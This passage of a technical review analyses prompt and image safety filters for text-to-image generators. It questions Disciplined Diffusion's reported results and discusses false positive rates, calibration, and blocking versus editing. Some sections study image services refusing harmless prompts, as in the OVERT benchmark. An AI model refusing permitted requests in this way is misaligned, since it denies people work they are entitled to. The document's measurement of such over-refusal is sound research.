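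Otsu's method always puts some squares in the group to blur unless all the values are equal, so a harmless picture from a wrongly flagged prompt will nearly always lose some detail. The comparison between picture and examples is also questionable, because the example embeddings come from the projection network, which learns only from text, while the picture's embedding comes from CLIP's image encoder. Nothing in the training keeps the two embedding spaces aligned.

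### Nudity removal on four test sets

The main measure is the nudity removal rate. NudeNet, an automatic detector, counts exposed body parts in pictures made with and without the safeguard:

$$\text{removal rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{exposed parts with the safeguard}}{\text{exposed parts without it}}$$

*SafeGen* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) counted 4,533 exposed body parts without its safeguard and 27 with it, a removal rate of 99.4%. The measure counts body parts, not prompts, so a few very explicit pictures can change it a lot. It also doesn't cover violence or any other kind of harm, which Zhang and colleagues didn't test.

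The results below are for Stable Diffusion 1.4 unless version 2.1 is specified. SneakyPrompt has two variants, one that uses ordinary words and one that uses made-up words.

| Safeguard | SneakyPrompt, ordinary | SneakyPrompt, made-up | I2P, sexual | NSFW-56k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-CLIP (replaces the text encoder) | 44.5% | 37.9% | 34.3% | 48.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (trained on filtered data) | 64.9% | 54.1% | 47.5% | 66.4% |
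| Standard image filter | 71.2% | 71.4% | 74.7% | 72.9% |
| ESD (trains the generator to forget nudity) | 84.2% | 85.3% | 63.9% | 74.4% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest setting | 81.8% | 80.3% | 82.6% | 73.6% |
| SafeGen (trains the generator to obscure nudity) | 98.2% | 98.0% | 92.7% | 99.4% |
| Disciplined Diffusion | 99.5% | 98.4% | 96.7% | 99.7% |

Disciplined Diffusion has the highest score on every set, but its lead over SafeGen is at most 4 points. The two systems probably weren't given the same test, because every comparison figure outside the Safe-CLIP row is identical to the one Li and colleagues published two years earlier. The two papers also share a discrepancy, with Stable Diffusion 2.1 scoring 64.9% in one table and 58.8% in another on what seems to be the same collection.

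The body-part counts also suggest that Zhang and colleagues reused the older percentages. On NSFW-56k with no safeguard active, they found about 635 detections in the most common of six categories, so the total can't be more than about 3,800. Li and colleagues counted 4,533. The two teams must have used different pictures, categories or detector settings.

Such differences can change results by far more than 4 points. *SafeGuider* retested SafeGen and reported removal rates of 58.6% on sexual I2P prompts and 85.6% on SneakyPrompt. In the same tests, ESD's rate on I2P was 81.0%, compared with 63.9% in the table. The evidence doesn't show that Disciplined Diffusion is better than SafeGen, although a removal rate above 96% on all four sets would be a strong result if others could reproduce it.

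Blurring may also make less difference to people than to the detector. Li and colleagues asked 82 adults to judge pictures in which an automatic tool had put a mosaic over the nudity it detected. On average, the participants still considered 45.8% of the pictures sexually explicit. Zhang and colleagues didn't ask people to judge their blurred pictures.

A second metric, the CLIP score, uses cosine similarity to measure how well a picture matches its prompt, so a low score is desirable for harmful prompts. Disciplined Diffusion's scores on NSFW-56k barely changed with prompt length, ranging from 16.8 to 17.3, while SafeGen's ranged from 16.0 to 18.3. This is mildly reassuring about the risk that extra scenery dilutes a prompt's harmful content, but the score reflects both stages of the system. Flag rates by prompt length would have been a more direct test.

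### What the flag rates show

The clearest results for retrieval are the flag rates, which measure the share of prompts that the system sends to the editing stage and range from 0.91 to 0.99 across four sets and five thresholds. Zhang and colleagues also report bypass rates of 0.14 to 0.24. These measure the share of prompts whose final picture the standard image filter still classifies as harmful.

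The table shows the results at the default threshold of 0.05. The last column, calculated from the flag rate, gives the highest possible bypass rate if the system blocked every flagged prompt.

| Test set | Flagged | Still harmful after editing | Maximum with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P, sexual | 98% | 14% | 2% |
| SneakyPrompt, ordinary words | 99% | 18% | 1% |
| SneakyPrompt, made-up words | 99% | 20% | 1% |
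| NSFW-56k | 94% | 17% | 6% |

If these figures are right, most of the remaining harm comes from pictures that the system flagged but failed to make safe by editing. On the SneakyPrompt set with made-up words, the retrieval stage missed only about 1% of prompts, so editing must have failed on about 19%. For an operator who cared only about stopping harmful pictures, it would be better to block flagged prompts rather than edit their pictures.

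Zhang and colleagues don't provide an undefended baseline to compare with the bypass rates. In the *SafeGuider* tests, the standard image filter caught about 60% of sexual I2P prompts, so a 14% bypass rate would be a large improvement. But *Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning* (2025), which used NudeNet as the detector, found nudity in only 24.7% of Stable Diffusion's pictures from such prompts. How much the system reduces harm therefore depends heavily on the detector.

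Zhang and colleagues also read too much into small differences between thresholds. For made-up words, the bypass rate was 0.20, 0.22, 0.21 and 0.19 as the threshold rose from 0.05 to 0.20. They suggest that these prompts benefit from a more permissive threshold. But the flag rate stayed at 0.99, so almost all the prompts were handled the same way at every threshold, and the differences probably come from randomness in the pictures.

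Disciplined Diffusion uses a threshold of 0.05 because it had the lowest average bypass rate on the four harmful sets, 0.173. Choosing a threshold this way ignores how many harmless prompts are wrongly flagged, so it favours a screen that flags everything. The main results also come from prompts used to choose the threshold.

### Neighbours and the projection network

Zhang and colleagues varied $K$, the number of neighbours retrieved from each side of the library, and found that performance on SneakyPrompt peaked when $K$ was near 11. With three or fewer neighbours, the score was unreliable and the blurring was imprecise. With 20 or more, the search retrieved weakly related examples, with similarities of only 0.07 to 0.17 for one explicit prompt.

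This is the best published evidence that several neighbours work better than one, but it has three weaknesses:

- The retrieved harmful examples also determine which parts of the picture the system blurs. A larger $K$ could improve the blurring without improving detection, and Zhang and colleagues don't report flag rates for different values of $K$.
- They don't say whether they retrained the final classifier for each $K$. The nearest neighbour is always at least as similar as the average of 11, so a classifier trained on averages would receive unfamiliar inputs when $K$ is 1.
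- Even with $K = 1$, the system compares the prompt with a harmless example as well as a harmful one. The test is therefore about averaging, and the baseline is not a pairwise check.

Disciplined Diffusion attributes the peak to the "intrinsic dimensionality" of sexual content in the embedding space, roughly the number of independent ways it varies. The paper doesn't explain how it estimated this number, and there is little reason to expect 11 to suit a library with more or fewer examples of each kind of harm.

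Another experiment removed one component at a time:

| Version | Nudity removed | CLIP score, harmful prompts | CLIP score, harmless captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0% | 21.77 | 24.56 |
| Retrieval, with flagged prompts blocked | 74.5% | 21.38 | 24.38 |
| Editing applied to every picture | 65.2% | 23.15 | 23.60 |
| Full system without the projection network | 83.2% | 19.67 | 24.10 |
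| Full system | 92.8% | 17.79 | 24.45 |

Without the projection network, nudity removal fell by 9.6 points and harmless pictures matched their captions less well. This supports training an extra layer on top of CLIP, but a pairwise check can use such a layer too, as Latent Guard does. The experiment doesn't include a version without the harmless examples or one that compares prompts with single concepts.

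### Results that cannot all be right

The full system removes 92.8% of nudity in this table but 99.5% in the main results and in a test of combinations with other safeguards. Zhang and colleagues say that the component and combination tests used the same sampling procedure, so a different sample size shouldn't explain the gap. The label "SneakyPrompt-N" is ambiguous, because N stands for natural words in some places and nonsense words in others, but that doesn't explain the gap either, since the main result for nonsense words is 98.4%.

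Li and colleagues report the same figures, 92.8% and 17.79, for SafeGen alone in their combination test on SneakyPrompt. Two systems are unlikely to match on both figures by chance, and a copying error would explain the match. If the full system's true score is 99.5%, removing the projection network lowers it by 16.3 points instead of 9.6.

The 74.5% removal rate for blocking is harder to explain. If retrieval flags 99% of SneakyPrompt prompts and the system blocks them all, only 1% can produce a picture. For 25.5% of the nudity to remain, that 1% would need to produce about 25 times as many exposed body parts per prompt as the average. The removal rate would make more sense if retrieval had flagged only about three quarters of the prompts.

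In the *SafeGuider* tests, three screens (SafeGuider's own classifier, GuardT2I and an off-the-shelf text classifier) each missed under 7% of SneakyPrompt prompts. Disciplined Diffusion's retrieval stage would be among the best detectors if its flag rate is 99%, but worse than all three if it is 75%. The two sets of tests did not necessarily use the same prompts, but a difference this large would be hard to attribute to the choice of prompts.

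The CLIP score of the blocking version is also surprising. The standard image filter, which replaces flagged pictures with black ones, reduced the score on harmful prompts from 21.77 to 19.01 while removing 71.2% of nudity. Retrieval with blocking removed slightly more nudity but reduced the score only to 21.38. Leaving blocked prompts out of the average could explain the smaller drop in the score, but not the removal rate.

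Editing every picture removed 65.2% of the nudity, against 92.8% for the full system, which edits only the flagged ones. It should remove at least as much as the full system, unless editing sometimes adds nudity. Perhaps this version also lost access to the retrieved examples and had to locate harmful regions without them. If so, the gap would show that retrieval helps guide the blurring, but would reveal little about how well the system detects harmful prompts.

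A more basic problem is that some of the example pictures do not fit the method as described. Zhang and colleagues describe outputs that are not blurred, including a scene in which two partly naked figures have become fully clothed. Blurring parts of a finished picture cannot produce clothes. Either the examples come from a different version of the system or the description leaves out a step, and the main results may have the same problem.

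### The missing false positive rate

Zhang and colleagues don't report how many harmless prompts the system flags, so it could have reached its high flag rates by flagging almost everything. They use COCO captions as harmless prompts and measure the quality of the resulting pictures. The CLIP score was 24.45 with the system and 24.56 without a safeguard, and a measure of visual difference was 0.78 in both cases.

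Many false positives could leave these averages almost unchanged, because slightly blurring part of a picture may hardly affect how well it matches the caption. Editing every picture lowered the CLIP score by 0.96, and the full system lowered it by 0.11. If the loss is proportional to the number of edited pictures, the full system edited about 11% of harmless ones. But the text accompanying the table gives the score for editing everything as 24.4 instead of 23.60, which would raise the estimate to about 69%.

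The blocking version's results suggest a much lower rate. In the *SafeGuider* tests, two screens that blocked many harmless prompts lost 6 to 8 points for each picture they replaced with a black one. At that rate, the blocking version of Disciplined Diffusion, which lost 0.18 points, would have blocked 2% to 3% of captions. Estimates from 2% to 69% are too far apart to replace a count of the flags, which would have required only the captions and the retrieval stage.

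A low rate on COCO would also be weak evidence about harmless prompts close to a prohibited subject. Zhang and colleagues discuss only one such prompt, the one about a man licking a woman's hair.

*Disciplined Diffusion* justifies its approach partly by saying that existing filters and nudity detectors can wrongly flag up to 99% of harmless material, citing Li and colleagues. In that study, however, the unacceptable rate came from the tool that adds mosaics, and the standard image filter produced very few false positives. *SafeGuider* found that this filter blocked only 0.6% of COCO captions. Disciplined Diffusion may therefore have more false positives than the filter it is supposed to improve on.

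### Missing baselines and unknown training data

The standard image filter examines finished pictures, and the other comparison systems change the generator or its text encoder, so none of them reads the prompt and decides whether to block it. Zhang and colleagues cite GuardT2I but don't test it, and their reference list doesn't include Latent Guard. They argue that set-level checks are better than pairwise checks on prompts, but their experiments don't include one.

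They also don't give the source or size of the training set or the reference library. They describe the training set only as labelled prompts and the library as curated. This leaves several explanations for the high flag rates:

- The training set or library may contain prompts from the test collections, or near-copies of them. The flag rates would then partly measure recognition of stored prompts.
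- The training data may come from the same sources as the tests without sharing any prompts. Class-RAG's large improvement after Chen and colleagues added examples from the test collections shows how much this can help.
- The harmless examples may be photo captions. The system could then do well on COCO by recognising their style, but wrongly flag more elaborate prompts.
- The data may simply be better than what other screens learned from, in which case a pairwise check trained on it might do just as well.

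Publishing the prompts would let others check for overlap and rerun the tests. If some are too explicit to publish, readers could still answer most of these questions from a list of sources, the number of prompts in each category and the results of a search for near-copies of test prompts.

### A controlled comparison

A fair experiment would keep the encoder, projection network, training prompts and library the same and change only how the screen uses the retrieved examples. Four versions would separate the effect of averaging from that of harmless examples:

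| Version | Harmful neighbours | Harmless neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest harmful example | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful set | $K$ | 0 |
| Nearest pair | 1 | 1 |
| Both sets | $K$ | $K$ |

Comparing a prompt with only its nearest harmful example is a pairwise check, while Disciplined Diffusion compares it with the full sets of harmful and safe examples. Using only the nearest harmful example and the nearest safe one has a precedent in *TIDIER* (2026), a safeguard that operates during generation and subtracts the highest similarity to a safe concept from the highest similarity to a harmful one.

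A fifth version should be a plain classifier that takes the projected embedding and retrieves nothing. *SafeGuider* shows that this is a hard baseline to beat, since its classifier wrongly flagged less than 1% of harmless captions.

The researchers should train the final classifier separately for each version and choose $K$ on validation prompts. Each version also needs its own threshold, set so that all five wrongly flag the same share of harmless prompts, for instance 1%. The harmless prompts should include ordinary user requests and near-concept benign prompts as well as photo captions.

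The harmful test prompts should include rewordings, as well as concepts missing from the training data and the library. After the first test, the researchers can add a few examples of each missing concept to the library and test again.

The possible results would support different explanations:

| Result at the same false positive rate | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All four retrieval versions do about equally well | The projection network or the training data produces the gain |
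| The two versions with harmless neighbours do better | Harmless examples matter |
| The two versions with $K$ neighbours do better | Averaging matters |
| Only both sets together do better | Averaging and harmless examples work in combination |
| The plain classifier matches both sets | Learning from labels matters, and retrieval mainly makes updates easier |
| The advantage of both sets disappears on missing concepts | The gain depends on having similar examples in the library |

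If all four versions do equally well, repeating the test with raw CLIP embeddings would show how much the projection network contributes. It would also show whether training pushed the harmful examples so close together that retrieving several of them adds nothing.

The test also needs to cover many concepts. Suppose that, of all harmful prompts, 10% are caught only by one version and 5% only by the other. With 1,000 independent prompts, the 95% margin of error for this 5-point advantage would be about 2.4 points. If the prompts cover 50 concepts with 20 prompts each, and the differences within a concept have a correlation of 0.3, the margin grows to 6.2 points and the advantage could be due to chance. With 200 concepts and five prompts each, the margin is about 3.5 points, which is small enough to detect the advantage.

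This experiment requires no pictures, so it would cost little to run. The editing stage needs a separate test that compares blocking with editing on the same flagged prompts, and people should judge some of the edited pictures. Each prompt should start from the same random noise under both treatments, as in *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026), which used the same random seeds for every method. Any difference between the treatments would then come from what the system did to the picture, not from the starting noise.

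## Setting the threshold and counting false positives

In the earlier example of 10,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful, the screen had a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, but only about 15% of its 585 flags were correct. Harmless prompts outnumbered harmful ones by 99 to 1, so the 5% false positive rate produced 495 wrong flags, far more than the 100 harmful prompts in the set.

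The balance between correct and wrong flags depends on two ratios:

$$\frac{\text{correct flags}}{\text{wrong flags}} = \frac{\text{detection rate}}{\text{false positive rate}} \times \frac{\text{harmful prompts}}{\text{harmless prompts}}$$

The first ratio, which is 18 in this example, depends on the screen and its threshold, while the second depends on the service's users. The table keeps the same screen and a total of 10,000 prompts, and changes only the share of prompts that are harmful.

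| Share of harmful prompts | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 2% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

Most published tests resemble the last row, while most services probably resemble the first two. When harmful prompts are rare, lowering the false positive rate increases the proportion of correct flags more than raising the detection rate does. If 1% of prompts are harmful, perfect detection would raise that proportion from 15% to only 17%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 27%. The false positive rate would have to fall to 0.9% for half the flags to be correct, or to 0.09% if only 0.1% of prompts were harmful.

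An operator can estimate the share of prompts that are harmful from the proportion that the screen flags. If $F$ is that proportion, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate, the harmful share is $(F - f)/(d - f)$. With a 90% detection rate, a 5% false positive rate and 5.85% of prompts flagged, this gives 1%. But a small error in $f$ can change the estimate considerably. If the true false positive rate were 4.5%, the same 5.85% would imply a harmful share of 1.6%. Having people review a few hundred randomly chosen flags is a more reliable way to find out how many are correct.

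The false positive rate per prompt understates how likely a user is to be wrongly flagged. At a 5% rate, someone who sends 20 harmless prompts has a 64% chance of at least one wrong flag, if the errors are independent. In practice the errors will cluster, so a medical illustrator may be flagged every day while someone who draws landscapes is never flagged.

### Calibrating on harmless prompts

To control the false positive rate, an operator can set the threshold using harmless prompts that played no part in training. Li and colleagues give a simple rule for this in their work on Conditional Semantic Trajectory Interception (CSTI), the check that runs during generation. The rule works with any risk score, including the margin of a set-level check. If $s$ is the score of a new prompt and $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the scores of the calibration prompts, one computes

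$$p(s) = \frac{1 + \text{number of } s_i \ge s}{n + 1}$$

and flags the prompt if $p(s)$ is at most a chosen level $\alpha$. CSTI uses 200 calibration prompts and a level of 0.075. It therefore flags a prompt only if at most 14 of the 200 score as high or higher, since 15/201 is just below 0.075 and 16/201 is above it. The value $p(s)$ is a rank and doesn't give the probability that the prompt is harmless.

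The rule guarantees a limit on the false positive rate if the new harmless prompt and the calibration prompts are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of their scores is equally likely. Random draws from the same stream of prompts meet this condition. The new prompt is then equally likely to take any of the 201 ranks, so its chance of landing in the top 15 is 15/201, or about 7.5%. Ties can only lower this figure. The limit holds however the scores are distributed, but it doesn't indicate the detection rate.

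The guarantee is an average over many possible calibration sets. With one set of 200 prompts, the true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 11%. With 2,000 prompts, the range narrows to between 6.4% and 8.7%. A small set also limits how low the target false positive rate can be, because $p(s)$ is never lower than $1/(n+1)$. With 200 prompts, the lowest usable target is 0.5%, and the 0.09% rate in the example above would require more than 1,100 prompts.

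Exchangeability fails when users start writing differently. Suppose an operator calibrates a screen to wrongly flag 5% of harmless English prompts, and the service then opens in a country where the screen wrongly flags 30%. HyPE, the screen that models only harmless prompts, had false positive rates of about that size on translated captions. If the new users send a tenth of all prompts, the overall rate rises to 7.5%. The operator might not notice that increase, even though the new users' rate is six times everyone else's. Calibrating separately for each language would prevent this, if there are enough prompts in each.

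CSTI's own results suggest that exchangeability can fail even in a laboratory. At the 7.5% level, the full detector wrongly flagged an average of 4.2% of harmless test prompts, while versions that read the generator at only one step flagged 15.9%, 13.5% and 10.4%. If the prompts were exchangeable, all four averages should be close to 7.5%. Chance could explain part of the difference, especially if the detectors shared the same 200 calibration prompts, but it is unlikely to explain a rate as high as 15.9%. The calibration and test prompts may have come from different sources.

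In a set-level check, calibration prompts that were also in the reference library would match themselves, and the resulting threshold would flag too many new prompts. Any change to the library can change the scores, so the operator has to recompute the threshold after each update. This takes little time because the embeddings of the calibration prompts stay the same.

Calibration prompts from real traffic will include some harmful ones. If 1% of traffic is harmful, a set of 200 prompts would contain about two harmful ones, which would probably take two of the 14 places above the threshold and make the screen slightly more lenient. At a level of 0.5%, which allows no calibration prompt to score as high as a flagged one, a single harmful prompt could leave the screen flagging almost nothing. People should therefore check the highest-scoring calibration prompts by hand.

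False positives also add up across detectors. CSTI uses a separate detector for each concept. Nine detectors with a false positive rate of 5% each would together flag 37% of harmless prompts if their errors were independent. To keep the total at or below 5% however much their errors overlap, each would need a rate of about 0.56%. A pairwise check avoids this problem if the operator calibrates a single threshold on a prompt's highest similarity to any concept, instead of one per concept.

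### Screens compared at the same false positive rate

Li and colleagues compared CSTI with six other checks on six collections of nudity prompts and two of violence prompts. They set each threshold so that the check flagged 5% of 300 harmless test prompts. The table gives average detection rates on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with nudity and violence weighted equally in the last column.

| Check | What it reads | Nudity | Violence | Overall |
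|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | Prompt | 22% | 28% | 25% |
| GuardT2I | Prompt embedding | 59% | 21% | 40% |
| Latent Guard | Prompt embedding | 43% | 37% | 40% |
| DAG | Generator's activity | 68% | 31% | 49% |
| Wukong | Generator's activity | 83% | 85% | 84% |
| IGD | Generator's activity | 94% | 87% | 91% |
| CSTI | Generator's activity | 98% | 92% | 95% |

Latent Guard, the only check here that compares prompts with single concepts, detected 19% to 56% of harmful prompts, depending on the collection. It ties with GuardT2I overall only because of the weighting. GuardT2I was much better on nudity and much worse on violence, so the choice between them depends on what a service needs to block.

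Filters can catch far fewer harmful prompts when the false positive rate is fixed at a low level. In the *SafeGuider* tests, apparently the same text classifier caught 98% of Ring-A-Bell prompts but blocked 35% of COCO captions. In the other study, at a 5% false positive rate, it caught only 26% of the Ring-A-Bell nudity prompts. GuardT2I's detection rate fell less, from 99% to 85%. The two studies may have used different prompts under the same name, but much of the classifier's success in the *SafeGuider* tests probably came from a threshold that blocked too many harmless prompts for any service to use.

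This comparison comes from the CSTI paper itself, and several choices favoured CSTI. It used a separate detector for each concept and generator, trained on 144 examples of the concept and 256 harmless ones, while the prompt screens were general-purpose tools. CSTI also decides only after the generator has run 15 of its 50 steps, so it has more information than a prompt screen but uses more computation. A service could run a prompt screen that needs little computation first, then CSTI.

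Some of the smaller differences are noise. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 share a text encoder, so a check that uses only the prompt should score the same on both, but GuardT2I's results differ by up to 1.4 points between them. The gap between 40% and 95% is far too large to be noise.

The test didn't include a set-level retrieval method, so it doesn't show whether comparing prompts with sets would beat Latent Guard's 40%. Disciplined Diffusion flagged at least 94% of the prompts in every harmful collection at its default threshold, but this result doesn't belong in the table because it has no accompanying false positive rate.

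### Harmless prompts that look risky

A false positive rate depends on which harmless prompts the tester chooses. Cheng and colleagues built OVERT to measure refusals of harmless prompts that look dangerous. In one example, DALL-E 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro refused to draw a tutorial on destroying structures with fireworks in the game Minecraft.

Cheng and colleagues started with harmless requests that language models tend to refuse and had another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, turn them into descriptions of pictures. For violence and discrimination, where the original requests were too mild, Gemini wrote new prompts. It then removed any prompts it judged harmful. People checked a sample of 100 prompts per category and agreed with more than 92% of Gemini's "harmless" labels in each. Cheng and colleagues then removed near-duplicates, gave each remaining prompt eight times to Chameleon, a model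 that handles both text and images, and kept the prompts it refused often enough.

The next table shows five image services' refusal rates on a sample of 1,800 of these harmless prompts and on the harmful counterparts.

| Generator | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with an image filter | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| DALL-E 3 through its programming interface | 18.5% | 57.2% |
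| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% |
| DALL-E 3 through the ChatGPT website | 51.7% | 76.3% |

DALL-E 3's API was three times as likely to refuse a harmful prompt as a harmless one. For the other four generators, the ratio was between about 1.5 and 1.7, compared with 18 in the worked example. In the category of illegal activities, FLUX1.1 Pro and the ChatGPT version of DALL-E 3 refused more harmless prompts than harmful ones. These generators are no longer current, and newer ones may do better.

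Cheng and colleagues selected prompts that another model had refused, so the percentages don't estimate false positives among ordinary users. Some of the refusals may also have been justified. Stable Diffusion generated images for nearly all the harmless prompts, and three vision-language models judged 10.8% of those images harmful by majority vote.

Li and colleagues used 200 OVERT prompts to further train the checks that allow it, then tested every check on the remaining 1,600. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the text classifier wrongly flagged 38.4% of the prompts, GuardT2I 32.5%, Latent Guard 16.4% and CSTI 5.3%. DAG came closest to CSTI, at 7.8%. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, DAG wrongly flagged slightly fewer prompts than CSTI, 8.1% against 8.3%.

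CSTI's result has two weaknesses. Li and colleagues don't report detection rates after the adaptation, so the 5.3% and the 95% may not describe the same detector. They also don't specify which concept the detector was looking for. OVERT covers nine categories, including privacy and copyright, and a nudity detector would probably not flag most of those prompts. Latent Guard screens for a much wider range of harms, so it has more chances to make a mistake.

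COCO captions are an easier test because they describe everyday photographs of meals, pets, traffic and sport, and rarely mention anything close to a prohibited subject. Their plain style also differs from the way people write prompts for image generators. A screen can accept nearly all of them even if it can't tell surgery from gore. HyPE wrongly flagged about 1% of COCO captions but 44% of the harmless rewrites in the SneakyPrompt set.

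A high rate on COCO is still a clear warning. Some screens do about as badly on plain captions as on OVERT:

| Screen | COCO captions wrongly flagged | OVERT prompts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 35% | 38.4% |
| GuardT2I | 33% to 48% | 32.5% |
| Latent Guard | 13.5% to 16% | 16.4% |
| Stable Diffusion's image filter | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The figures come from several studies that used different thresholds, and the adaptation may have lowered some of the OVERT rates. Even so, the first three screens evidently make many mistakes that have little to do with risky-looking subjects.

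To make a test harder, its harmless prompts should resemble what the service prohibits. *InGuard* screens for five protected cartoon characters and for sexual and gory content. Its harmless test prompts include some about other characters from the same franchises and some about lookalikes, such as a round blue robot animal without ears. According to the paper, an earlier benchmark made its harmless prompts by deleting the prohibited concept or borrowing captions from the web, and neither method targets cases close to the boundary.

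Testers should report separate false positive rates for harmless prompts that are close to a prohibited subject and for other harmless prompts, then weight the rates by how often each kind occurs. Suppose 2% of a service's harmless prompts are close to a prohibited subject, and the screen wrongly flags 40% of those and 1% of the rest. The overall false positive rate is about 1.8%, and the prompts close to a prohibited subject account for almost half of the false positives.

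### Where the 99% figure comes from

Zhang and colleagues criticize existing filters for a false positive rate of up to 99%, citing the SafeGen study by Li and colleagues (a different team from the one behind CSTI). The figure refers to two tools, Stable Diffusion's image filter and the text classifier.

The SafeGen study doesn't support this figure for the image filter. The main experiments tested the filter on sexual prompts, where it removed 71% to 75% of the nudity. The tests on harmless prompts used 25,000 COCO captions and left out the filter, on the grounds that it "does not affect benign image generation". The text classifier isn't among the eight baselines in the main comparison. The abstract gives a similar number, 99.4%, but that is the share of nudity that SafeGen removed.

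Other measurements of the image filter, such as 0.6% on COCO captions and 2.0% on OVERT, are far below 99%. *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* (2022) reports that the filter replaced 4,620 pictures, 1.76% of those generated, with black ones. Some of these replacements were mistakes, including some for the term "system clock", while others came from explicit terms. Even if all of them had been mistakes, the false positive rate would have been about 2%, unless a large share of all the pictures were explicit.

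The image filter misses too much, blocking only 3.0% of OVERT's harmful prompts and 16.5% of the sexual ones. Cheng and colleagues attribute this partly to its short list of concepts, most of them sexual. The filter compares each picture with these concepts one at a time, using cosine similarity in CLIP's space. This pairwise check produces few false positives, which undermines the argument that comparing single concepts inevitably produces many.

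The text classifier's false positive rate of 35% to 38% is a more serious problem, but it is still far below 99%. Any screen can reach 99% if someone sets its threshold low enough, so a false positive rate means little without its threshold and detection rate.

### Choosing a response to a flag

Blocking is the simplest response to a flagged prompt, but a milder one reduces the harm of a false positive and lets the operator flag more prompts. Suppose blocking a harmless prompt counts as a loss of 1 and releasing a harmful picture counts as a loss of 50. If $p$ is the probability that a prompt is harmful, the expected loss is $50p$ for passing it and $1 - p$ for blocking it. Blocking is better when $p$ is above about 2%.

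A second check might impose an average loss of 0.1 units on a harmless user, through a short delay and an occasional refusal, and miss a tenth of harmful prompts. Sending a prompt to this check has an expected loss of $5p + 0.1(1 - p)$. The policy with the lowest expected loss passes prompts with $p$ below about 0.2%, sends those between 0.2% and 15% to the second check, and blocks the rest. The loss values are invented, but any mild response that burdens harmless users little and is reasonably effective leads to a similar division into three groups.

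The probabilities have to match the service's own traffic. A classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts will overstate the risk when only 1% are harmful. A score of 0.5 then corresponds to a 1% probability that the prompt is harmful, and a score of 0.05 to about 0.05%. If Disciplined Diffusion's training set was balanced, its default threshold would send many prompts with almost no risk to the editing stage.

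*InGuard*, from September 2026, has a three-way policy of this kind. A small classifier grades each prompt's sexual and gory content from 0 to 5 and checks for the protected characters. The system blocks prompts with the highest grades, edits the embeddings of those in the middle group and passes the rest unchanged. If a prompt's only problem is a protected character, the system edits its embedding instead of blocking it immediately. About halfway through generation, a detector checks every picture, including those from edited prompts.

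The paper compares this system with a conventional one that screens the prompt and the finished picture and rejects whatever it flags. Across five generators, the conventional system blocked 9.3% to 10.6% of harmless requests. *InGuard* blocked or noticeably changed 2.6% to 4.5%, while 97.9% to 98.8% of all requests ended safely, at least as many as with the conventional system. The two systems used different classifiers and unmatched thresholds, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the milder response. With the generator Z-Image-Turbo, the prompt classifier wrongly flagged 6.6% of harmless prompts, but the whole system blocked or noticeably changed only 2.6% of harmless requests. With Qwen-Image, the figures were 5.0% and 4.5%, so editing seems to have helped much less.

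| Response | What a wrongly flagged user gets | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Block the prompt | No picture | None from flagged prompts |
| Rewrite the prompt | A picture that may show something else | Depends on the rewriting |
| Edit the embedding | A picture that may differ from the request | 32% to 70% of unsafe pictures stayed unsafe in *InGuard* |
| Edit the picture | A picture with some parts blurred | 14% to 20% of pictures in Disciplined Diffusion |
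| Run a second check | A delay, and sometimes a refusal | Whatever the second check misses |

Embedding edits often fail, which is why *InGuard* needs its detector during generation. *SafeGuider* also returns a picture for every flagged prompt, by changing the prompt's tokens until its classifier accepts the embedding. It reports that this removed between 82% and 93% of sexually explicit content. An operator who cannot accept the remaining explicit content has to check the resulting pictures or block the prompts.

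Rewriting prompts can leave fewer harmless users with the picture they asked for. Cheng and colleagues had Gemini rewrite OVERT's harmless prompts about illegal activities. Imagen 3's refusal rate fell from 48% to 2%, but only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning, so the share that produced the requested picture fell from 52% to at most 44%. Rewriting helped with the ChatGPT version of DALL-E 3, which had refused 74% of prompts in the same category. There, the share rose from 26% to between 41% and 44%. Rewriting only the prompts that a screen has flagged would avoid changing the meaning of those that would have passed anyway.

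A second check can remove many false positives with little extra computation, because it runs only on flagged prompts. In the example of 10,000 prompts, it would run on 585. At the 0.383 seconds per prompt that Liu and colleagues measured for a large language model, this would take under four minutes, compared with more than an hour for all 10,000. If the second check also has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, and its errors are independent of the first check's, it flags 81 harmful prompts and about 25 harmless ones. The proportion of correct flags rises from 15% to 77%, while the overall detection rate falls from 90% to 81%.

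It is optimistic to assume that the two checks make independent errors, since both may wrongly flag a harmless prompt about surgery. If the second check wrongly confirmed 30% of the 495 harmless prompts, only 35% of the final flags would be correct. A second check that uses different evidence, such as the picture itself, is less likely to repeat the first one's mistakes than one that uses the same text embedding.
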